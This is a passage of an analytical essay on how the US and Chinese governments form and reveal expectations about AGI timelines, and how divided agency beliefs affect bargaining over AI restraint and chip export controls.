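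The methods also respond differently to news. Suppose all three agencies see a test result that is four times as likely if decisive AI is coming within the term. Their estimates rise to 94, 73 and 17 percent, and the average rises from 42 to 61 percent. A single rational person who started at 42 percent would move to 74. A government that averages its agencies' estimates therefore doesn't update as one rational person would, and a rival that assumes it does will expect too large a change of mind. Geometric pooling avoids this problem because it gives 68 percent whether the government pools the estimates before or after updating on the test result.

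Both methods can go wrong when agencies don't share their evidence. If two agencies each started at 10 percent and reached 40 percent on independent evidence, either average gives 40 percent. If they pooled their evidence, they should reach 80 percent, because each agency's evidence multiplies the odds by six.

Voting on the reasons doesn't settle the matter. The estimates of 80, 40 and 5 percent could rest on these views:

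| Agency | Does a decisive level exist? | If so, will it arrive within the term? | Will decisive AI arrive within the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control office | Yes (100%) | Yes (80%) | Yes (80%) |
| Intelligence service | Yes (100%) | No (40%) | No (40%) |
| Foreign ministry | No (6%) | Yes (80%) | No (5%) |

A majority says that a decisive level exists, and a majority says that it would arrive in time if it did, but a majority also says that decisive AI won't arrive within the term. The minister who writes the agenda can get either answer by choosing which question to put to the vote. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, on questions linked in this way, no voting procedure, including majority rule, can guarantee a consistent collective view if it counts every member equally, treats every question alike and accepts any consistent set of opinions.

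The agency in charge of an issue often sets policy on it. A could then ban chip sales to B because its export-control office thinks decisive AI is near, while its diplomats treat the talks as a minor matter because they think such AI is far off. B's analysts, assuming that A holds a single belief, would probably conclude that A expects a breakthrough and is feigning indifference in the talks. They would be wrong, because all of A's officials are saying what they believe.

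The diplomats might also sign something that their colleagues won't carry out. The foreign ministry would accept a plain freeze, which gives A 0.50, but the export-control office thinks a race is worth 0.56. If the shared loss from a race is as large as 0.3 and racing has no other costs, the positions reverse. The export-control office would then accept inspection costs of up to 0.08 to get a freeze, while the foreign ministry would accept no more than 0.005.

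### How division can help a deal

Disagreement inside a government sometimes makes an agreement possible. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and groups at home at the same time. His main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised new efforts to grow faster, and the United States committed to lifting controls on domestic oil prices.

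In each country, an influential minority within the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Officials in the West German chancellor's office and economics ministry favoured a stimulus but expected to lose to the finance ministry and the central bank. According to Putnam, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant throughout but "let himself be pushed" into what he privately wanted. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary, though he admits it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit.

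B, at 10 percent, might similarly have a minority of officials who think decisive AI is close and fear it. A's demand for restraint could strengthen them, which giving the sceptics more evidence would not do. This works only if such officials exist and have some power, and if A's demand doesn't make them look like A's agents. A government also has to get a deal accepted at home. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War, but domestic opposition defeated them.

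### The US Treasury, the Commerce Department and Nvidia's chips

In November 2026, a dispute inside the American government over Nvidia's AI chips became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated with Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which controls exports, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China, but that Commerce "has the pen".

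Two days later, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign of a split between agencies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Prensa Libre in *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división*, thought it suggested that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to issue the rule.

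The officials even disagreed about what the president had decided. Bessent told his interviewer that Trump wanted China to get nothing better than Nvidia's H100 chip. But Trump had allowed sales of the more powerful H200, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*.

The case is good evidence that the American government doesn't act on one view of China and chips, but poor evidence about AI timelines, because none of these officials gave a date for decisive AI. Hindustan Times describes the quarrel as one about whether economic deals and friendly relations with Beijing are worth the security risks. Lutnick said in an interview reported by Quartz that he wanted to sell chips to China so that its developers would become dependent on American technology, and that the chips would have to stay a step ahead of what China could build for itself. Someone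 could hold that view whether they expected decisive AI in three years or in thirty.

The case also differs from the example, in which one agency handles chips and another handles the talks. Bessent pushed for the chip rule and also leads the discussions with China on AI risk, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). He may hold a single view, that AI is dangerous enough to need both controls and talks, or he may regard the chips as a security matter and the talks as diplomacy.

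### When one probability is good enough

Allison himself thinks the unitary assumption is fruitful for many purposes. It works best when one leader decides. Lutnick said in Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) that Trump heard from many advisers but would make the final decision himself. When the president decides a question, a rival needs to know his estimate, and the agencies' estimates matter only as far as they change it. But many questions don't reach the president. Megaspeed, for example, stayed off the control list for months while four agencies wanted it on.

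The assumption also works if a government behaves as though it had one belief, even if nobody in it holds that belief. An outsider can test this by working out which probabilities would justify each decision. In the earlier example, B would lose half of the total stakes in a race that ends in decisive AI. If B refuses a freeze because it would lose 0.10 from inspections, it must put the probability of decisive AI below 20 percent, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Suppose B also spends 0.10 on a secure national stock of computing power, which would halve its loss if decisive AI arrived. That spending is justified only if the probability is above 40 percent, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. No single probability justifies both choices, so either two groups of officials made them or B wants the computers for something else.

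If the ranges overlap, an analyst can safely use a figure from the overlap in the model. If they don't, a separate figure for each decision is better than an average, because the average may not match the belief of anyone with the power to decide.

### How to read a government's belief

Evidence about what a government expects varies in quality. The ranking below puts the evidence that is hardest to fake or reverse first.

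1. **Budgets and irreversible acts.** A government that spends money or gives something up has paid for acting on its belief. Delivered chips are better evidence than licences to deliver them. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, but approvals aren't completed sales, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping. The weakness, as with data centres and export controls, is that most large acts have several possible motives. Budgets also lag, because they reflect what officials thought when they drew them up.

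2. **Binding plans.** Laws, regulations and official programmes with deadlines commit a government to something that others can check. They are easier to reverse than spending, and the text may reflect only the views of the officials who drafted it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing of some chips for China in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened access by another route. A reader who had only one of the two would get the wrong impression of American policy.

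3. **Leaders' speeches.** These matter most where the leader decides personally. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", which sounds like belief in a decisive threshold. He gave no date, however, and under his own executive order the word covers ordinary AI. Speeches also cost little and serve several audiences at once.

4. **Officials' interviews.** An interview may reveal a dispute that no official document mentions, but it is weak evidence of what the government as a whole believes. In 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Bessent praised a deal that let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026 he complained that controls were too slow, and a week later he said that no further restrictions on older chips were necessary. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Nvidia had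 designed the H20 to comply with export controls. But nobody could get a timeline out of them.

Evidence higher on the list should usually outweigh evidence lower down, except after a recent change of leader or policy, when a new speech may be a better guide than an old budget.

### Changes of government and of advisers

A restraint agreement might have to last for decades, and few governments or advisers stay in office that long. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a system of worldwide chip controls, shows how quickly a long-term policy can end. The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and then rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Treaties are harder to abandon than regulations, but a new government that thinks a treaty is based on a bad forecast can still withdraw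 or enforce it half-heartedly.

Advisers can have a similar effect without an election. The Los Angeles Times reports that advisers sceptical of commercial conflict with Beijing slowed the November chip rule. Asked about the dispute, Trump described two views and said neither was right or wrong. If a leader hasn't settled on an estimate, one resignation could change the country's working timeline. Departing officials also take with them knowledge from years of briefings and inspections that a successor can't easily get from the files.

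Each change of government in A puts the deal at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement spans three elections in A, each with a 30 percent chance of producing a government that would rather race. The agreement would then have only a 34 percent chance of lasting through all three. Knowing this before signing, B would hesitate to make large concessions at the start in return for restraint that A promises later.

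The parties could choose terms that would also suit their successors. With racing costs of 0.1 on each side, a sceptical government in A, at 5 percent, accepts any share above 0.41, while one at 80 percent insists on more than 0.56. B at 10 percent will let A have up to 0.62, and a B government that expects no decisive AI will go up to 0.60. Terms that give A between 0.56 and 0.60 would therefore remain acceptable after any of these changes of government. But B would be conceding more than A's present government requires, and its leaders would have to defend the extra concession at home as a precaution against an election in A.

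## What Washington expects

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the American administration changed, and so did the president's chief adviser on AI. Officials talked about AI constantly, but few of them tried to state a timeline, so a foreign analyst has to work out which of their remarks bear on one.

The formula for A's no-deal value, s + q<sub>A</sub>(w − s), helps to sort them:

- A date for the arrival of powerful AI affects q<sub>A</sub>, the chance that decisive AI arrives within the agreement's term.
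- A belief that AI can be decisive affects both terms. Without it q<sub>A</sub> is zero whatever the date, and the stronger it is, the larger w becomes.
- A wish to win appears nowhere in the formula, because every state prefers a larger share, whatever its timeline.

Much of the public record consists of statements that the US must win in AI, which officials could make whether they expect AGI in two years or never. In May 2025, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025), White House science director Michael Kratsios described his office's work this way: when the president says "we must win in artificial intelligence", his staff make sure that each agency does its part.

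### A "Manhattan Project" and a date after Biden

On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is closer to what Scher and colleagues call superintelligence than to what most forecasters call AGI, so the expected date for reaching it should be later.

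The comparison to the Manhattan Project implies strong expectations about AI. The wartime project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and its backers thought both that a bomb was feasible and that having it first mattered enormously. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was more cautious, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a weaker claim than saying they gain a lasting advantage. MeriTalk's account of the recommendation includes no date, and the commission can only advise, so the recommendation is weak evidence of what the government expected.

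The closest thing to an official date came from Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House. In the 2025 interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that his team had been laying a foundation for something that "was not going to arrive during our time in office" and that the next administration would have to address. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Buchanan seems to have been thinking of the years up to then, but he could also have meant that the next administration would have to keep preparing. The narrower estimate of two to three years came from Klein, who was describing how conversations about AI policy tend to begin.

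Interviews rank last as evidence, and Buchanan no longer spoke for any government. He also had a motive to make his team's work sound urgent, since its successors could undo it. But he wasn't negotiating with anybody, so he had little reason to adjust his date to influence Beijing. The Biden administration's worldwide chip controls fit what he said, though the administration could have had other reasons for them.

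In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China wants to replace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by Nukta. That year is China's target rather than a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since China could meet it with better factories and chatbots without anyone having built AGI.

### Advisers who dismissed imminent AGI

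The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CSET describes it as a strategy for maintaining American leadership, with three executive orders to carry out its main proposals. Those orders give the plan more weight than a speech, but they direct agencies to pursue that leadership without committing them to a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

Its authors were Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI. Seventeen days later Sacks published his own forecast, which New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" to predict that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the top models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking each other,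 and models were specialising in different kinds of work.

This is good evidence that nobody had a runaway lead in August 2025, but much weaker evidence that nobody will get one. The argument for a threshold concerns what happens once AI can do AI research well, and believers in a threshold would also expect companies to trade places before then. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is the kind of evidence that could change his assessment.

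Sacks still wanted America to win the AI race. He was pleased that five American companies were competing at the frontier, partly because this helped the country win. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make it lose, as Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Foreign analysts can't infer from a White House adviser's talk of a race that he expects it to end in superintelligence.

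Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, an essay that quotes him, argues that people who make this claim often mean only that AGI won't arrive within a very short period, but then set policy as if it were certain to be decades away.

The size of that window matters for bargaining. Suppose A's leaders see an 80 percent chance of decisive AI within an eight-year term, spread evenly at 10 percentage points a year. If they became certain that it wouldn't arrive in the first two years, they would rule out 20 of the original 100 points. Of the 80 left, 60 fall within the term, so their estimate would drop only to 75 percent. Even if Krishnan is right about the near future, A would still ask almost as much for its restraint.

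It was also convenient for both men to sound sceptical, because an administration's opposition to new AI rules is easier to defend if AGI is a long way off.

### "Only one winner"

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The order, printed in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes America as in "a race for global technology dominance" and AI as "an important frontier of scientific discovery". The first phrase expresses a wish to win, and the second could describe almost any new field of research.

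Trump's remarks at another signing ceremony that December come closer to expressing a belief that AI will be decisive. He said there could be only one winner, probably the United States or China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that AI was the biggest technological innovation in American history, and that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it. An Azerbaijani news story, Report's *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025), carried both men's comments.

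In his comment, as in his UN speech nine months later, Trump treats AI as a contest that somebody wins for good. Bessent's example supports that view less than he may have intended. If Chinese missiles can get through an American shield, China can still retaliate, and the two countries remain about as vulnerable to each other as they are now, as Fearon would expect. Neither man was reported as saying when this would happen.

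### Congress asks for a forecast

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee is to meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the committee's broad purpose as shaping the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI. According to Lawfare, senior defence officials are to forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for systems such as AGI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for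 Responsible Innovation, lists AGI "trajectories and timelines" among the committee's subjects.

This law is the strongest of the public documents that deal with timelines, because it binds the Pentagon and sets a deadline. But it shows only that Congress wanted an estimate. Even a legislator who gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years could sensibly have voted for a committee that meets four times a year.

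The law does not define AGI, so the committee can choose which milestone to use. Forecasts from 2026 show that this choice alone can move the predicted date by 20 years. *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), introduced that July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but the final law gave the committee a name that covers all AI.

The committee will also know that Beijing will read whatever it publishes, so any date it gives would need as much scrutiny as one given by a diplomat. A classified report would be more candid but would not help a foreign government estimate what Washington expects.

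In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators when she presented the document that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Because "defining technology for the 21st century" covers such a long period, agencies that disagreed about the speed of AI could all have accepted the phrase.

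In June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he attributes America's lead partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation, then warns of "new national security considerations" that agencies must handle together. He sounds more worried than Sacks did ten months earlier, but the warning could apply to models that help hackers today.

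### What "super intelligence" tells a foreign reader

The executive order of 29 September 2026, which renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", is strong evidence because it binds every federal agency, but it governs terminology and gives no AI timeline. In the order, Trump justifies the change by writing that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists first named the field. Hindustan Times gives another motive, improving the public's opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that the old word was "a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

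The new vocabulary makes official remarks harder to use as evidence of what Washington expects. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that Americans had just invented SI. In the technical sense of the term, this would mean that superintelligence already exists. According to Tom's Hardware, the latest models are nowhere near what experts mean by the word. Under the order's definition, Trump was claiming that Americans had just invented ordinary AI, which is 70 years old.

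An American diplomat who wanted to tell Beijing that machines far beyond human ability were ten years away would now have no approved word for them. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who uses the old term as "THE ENEMY", though he mentioned no penalty, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). In late November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, would soon make the new term, "super intelligence", mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

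The science adviser's proposed definition, due by late November, could restore the distinction. Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't specify whether he must publish it, and that only Congress can change the definition in law.

### The accord, the task force and the autumn speeches

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed a voluntary White House accord with the leaders of six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. A government that expected dangerous systems within a year or two might insist on more, unless it also thought, as Trump has argued, that binding rules would hand the race to China. The accord is therefore about as consistent with a short timeline as with a long one.

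Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump described super intelligence as something "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The comparison suggests an enormous effect but gives little indication of speed, since the Industrial Revolution took generations and spread well beyond the country where it began.

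Clayton took over the informal title of AI czar from Sacks, who had stepped down but still advises the president, as does Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The replacement of a venture capitalist with an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI more as a security question than it did. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) quotes him telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He was talking about the stakes and gave no date. His force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on about 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's, so two official documents that could contain a timeline may appear almost together.

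Bessent gave the most careful of the autumn speeches on 10 November, to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to keep competing for supremacy while cooperating on shared risks, and he said that the need for risk management would grow "as SI advances", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the reported passages, he describes steady progress with rising danger but mentions neither a threshold nor a year. But he was about to travel to China for a summit and had good reason to sound reassuring. At the signing ceremony eleven months earlier, he had argued for an American lead and made AI sound far more like a weapon.

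At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called SI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He later told NBC that he and Xi Jinping favoured minimal safeguards but hadn't defined them, according to a Reuters story that Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* relays in Romanian.

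In the two-state example, a leader may refuse limits without expecting to win soon. If racing costs A 0.1 of the stakes, A turns down a plain freeze only when it sees more than a 50 percent chance of decisive AI. If racing earns A 0.05 of the stakes through products and tax revenue, A turns down the freeze however low it puts that chance, even at zero. Trump's reasons in Shenzhen were mostly about growth and prosperity, which fits the second case better.

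### The range the record supports

| Statement or act | Kind of evidence | Date for AGI or superintelligence | AI as decisive | Wish to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's AGI programme, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | None reported | Implied | Yes |
| Buchanan, 2025 | Former official's interview | After January 2025, apparently by January 2029 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sacks, August 2025 | Adviser's post | No rapid take-off | Doubted | Yes |
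| Krishnan, 2025 | Adviser's post | Not imminent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trump, December 2025 | Leader's remark | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon committee, December 2025 | Law | Committee to study it | Left open | Implied |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | Executive order | None | No | Implied |
| Clayton, October 2026 | Interview | None reported | Partly | Yes |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Speech | None reported | No | Yes |

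The only estimate of when something like AGI will arrive is from a former official, who gave it after leaving office. Read literally, it puts the arrival before 2029. Sacks and Krishnan ruled out arrival during a period that has now largely passed, and neither gave a latest date. The public record is therefore consistent with decisive AI arriving by 2028 or never arriving.

The government's actions narrow the range a little. Officials who firmly expected a permanent winner by 2028 would have been very unlikely to approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, even to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The November rule on remote access to chips is evidence in the other direction, though it followed a long dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Overall, the government's behaviour looks closer to B's 10 percent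 than to A's 80 percent for any term of a few years. This is a guess, because the actions have several possible motives.

Washington leads in AI but may not expect advanced AI soon, and its resistance to limits may come mainly from what it expects to earn by building AI. If so, Beijing would be wrong to treat every American speech about winning as a forecast that advanced AI is near. It would also be wrong to count on this lasting, because new evidence from AI companies, or one new adviser, could quickly shorten Washington's timeline.

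### Who disagrees

The most vocal dissent comes from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would halt work on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal safety review is in place, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. That threshold is ten times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall below it. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause, a cabinet department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. These details come from Landes (2026), *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a reposted article of modest reliability.

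Legislators who want a permanent ban on superintelligence must think it is possible and very dangerous, but they could expect it in 2028 or 2060. In the example's terms, they differ from the White House mainly over k, the loss a race could cause everyone.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which gives these members more influence but no clear mandate. Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres. About 33 restrictive ones passed, and voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The two bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

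Disagreement inside the executive branch is harder to see. Outlook India, citing the Washington Post, reports that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of the risks to cybersecurity and national security. That suggests more concern about near-term abilities than Sacks expressed in 2025, but it isn't a dispute about timelines. The Pentagon committee's report may reveal such a dispute, because it goes to Congress at the end of January, when Democrats will have a majority and can hold hearings on it.

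## What Beijing expects

Chinese leaders put more of their AI policy into formal plans than American leaders do, and a plan with a deadline is usually better evidence of what leaders expect than a speech. But the deadlines in the Chinese plans are for how widely people and companies use AI, not for reaching AGI. The Chinese term for AGI also has a second, much more ordinary meaning, which can confuse foreign readers.

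### General AI in the official record

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The analyst Kyle Chan points out in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that the plan uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, "general artificial intelligence", only once, in a phrase about research on mathematical models. In 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition. He urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones", according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an essay for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Xi did not use the term for general AI.

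China's top leadership first used the term "general AI" in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, when the Politburo stressed developing it and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Party often clarifies such announcements in its own press. A couple of months later, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* clarified this one by distinguishing specialised AI, which does one set task, from general AI, which can take in text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to new problems.

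Chan concludes that the Politburo meant versatile AI rather than AGI as Americans understand it, but the article is less clear. In the passage Chan quotes, the writer gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes it as generalising in a human-like way. That could describe a good chatbot of 2023 or a modest version of AGI, but hardly superintelligence.

Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo session in April 2025, where he called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, again without mentioning AGI. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these figures as signals to officials and companies about where to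 direct their efforts, because they would be unworkable as actual targets.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, goes a little further. After listing technologies to encourage, including AI agents and robots, it includes an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this clause fills less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The post's author first took this as a sign that the drafters didn't understand how important AGI would be. The drafters may also have meant something else by "general artificial intelligence".

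### One term, two translations

*Tongyong* means "for general use", as in a universal phone charger. If the clause in the Five-Year Plan refers to AGI, looking for ways to build it is now a national aim. If it refers to general-purpose AI, the aim is to improve something that Chinese companies already sell. An official who held the second view could announce that general AI had arrived without alarming anybody. Washington has created the opposite difficulty by using "Super Intelligence" for ordinary software.

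Chan and Johnson read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions:

| Document or event | Chan | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | One mention in passing | Made general intelligence a research goal |
| Beijing city government's measures, 2023 | Ordinary support for AI under another name | First local policy to treat AGI as achievable |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | No mention of AGI | Tacit endorsement of AGI |
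| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | About applications, with no direct reference to AGI | Tied AGI to national modernisation |

Several of Johnson's interpretations depend on his translations. He translates a phrase from Xi's 2025 speech as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", then in the next paragraph translates the same Chinese words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The first version sounds like belief in a decisive threshold, while the second could describe competition in any industry. He also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, which told officials to coordinate "general large models" with "industry-specific large models", as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial policy. But "general" in that sentence distinguishes models like ChatGPT from models trained for a particular industry, such as steel.

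The Five-Year Plan is better evidence for Johnson, though it came out after his essay. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", in his translation, and the national plan now uses almost the same wording. Chan, writing a few weeks before the plan was adopted, found no comparable aim in national policy. A commenter on the forum post adds that five-year plans usually affect provincial leaders' promotions, so the clause should attract money. That may be so, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a visit to China's main AI conference in July, lists four measures by which the Party judges regional leaders: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. AGI research could help with innovation, but a new automated factory would please a governor's superiors sooner.

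### The case that Beijing isn't racing

Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's apparent lack of interest. Chinese officials and researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI soon. They don't expect the first country to reach AGI to keep its advantage. And they regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, whose benefits depend on how widely people use it. He notes that AI Plus closely resembles the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015, and that nobody "won" the internet. The Wire China's September 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

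Chan's second reason concerns China's ability to catch up, not the timing of decisive AI. He quotes Yao Shunyu, whom the Chinese internet company Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Yao argues that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. In the two-state example, this belief lowers w, the leader's share after decisive AI arrives. Suppose B's leaders see a 40 percent chance of such AI within the term but expect A to end up with only 0.55 of the stakes, because B will soon catch up. Racing is then worth 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.48 to them, the same as when B gave decisive AI a 10 percent chance and expected A to get 0.7. American negotiators would see the same reluctance to make concessions for restraint in both cases, and could easily mistake confidence about catching up for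 a belief in a long timeline.

Spending, like the documents, suggests that Beijing is not racing to AGI. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", and judged that the Skeptic had the better case. The Bank of China had just promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, to cover robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and computing. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. China's industry ministry put general AI in the same category as the metaverse. One of its funding rounds named general AI as a priority but sought data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

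The Believer answers that American export controls had left China without the chips for larger clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small centres that often stood idle. The Skeptic's argument seems stronger, because a government in a hurry could have brought the chips together. Regulators weren't in a hurry either in 2023, when they made the search company Baidu wait months for a licence to offer its chatbot to the general public.

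These figures are almost two years old. Chan offers a more durable test by listing three things Beijing would do if it were sprinting. It would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop companies from publishing their best models. In February 2026 it was doing none of these.

The chip test only rules out a very short timeline. A government that expected AGI within two years would buy every foreign chip on offer, but one that expected it in ten might prefer to protect Huawei's orders now to avoid depending on American suppliers when it mattered. The test of open models may be starting to give a different result. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. But heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin that month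 that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing. Graylin suggests three possible explanations: the laboratories don't know yet, officials disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction is narrower than the reports implied. Even a strict rule might reflect fear of losing valuable know-how more than any expectation of AGI.

### The case that AGI has become central

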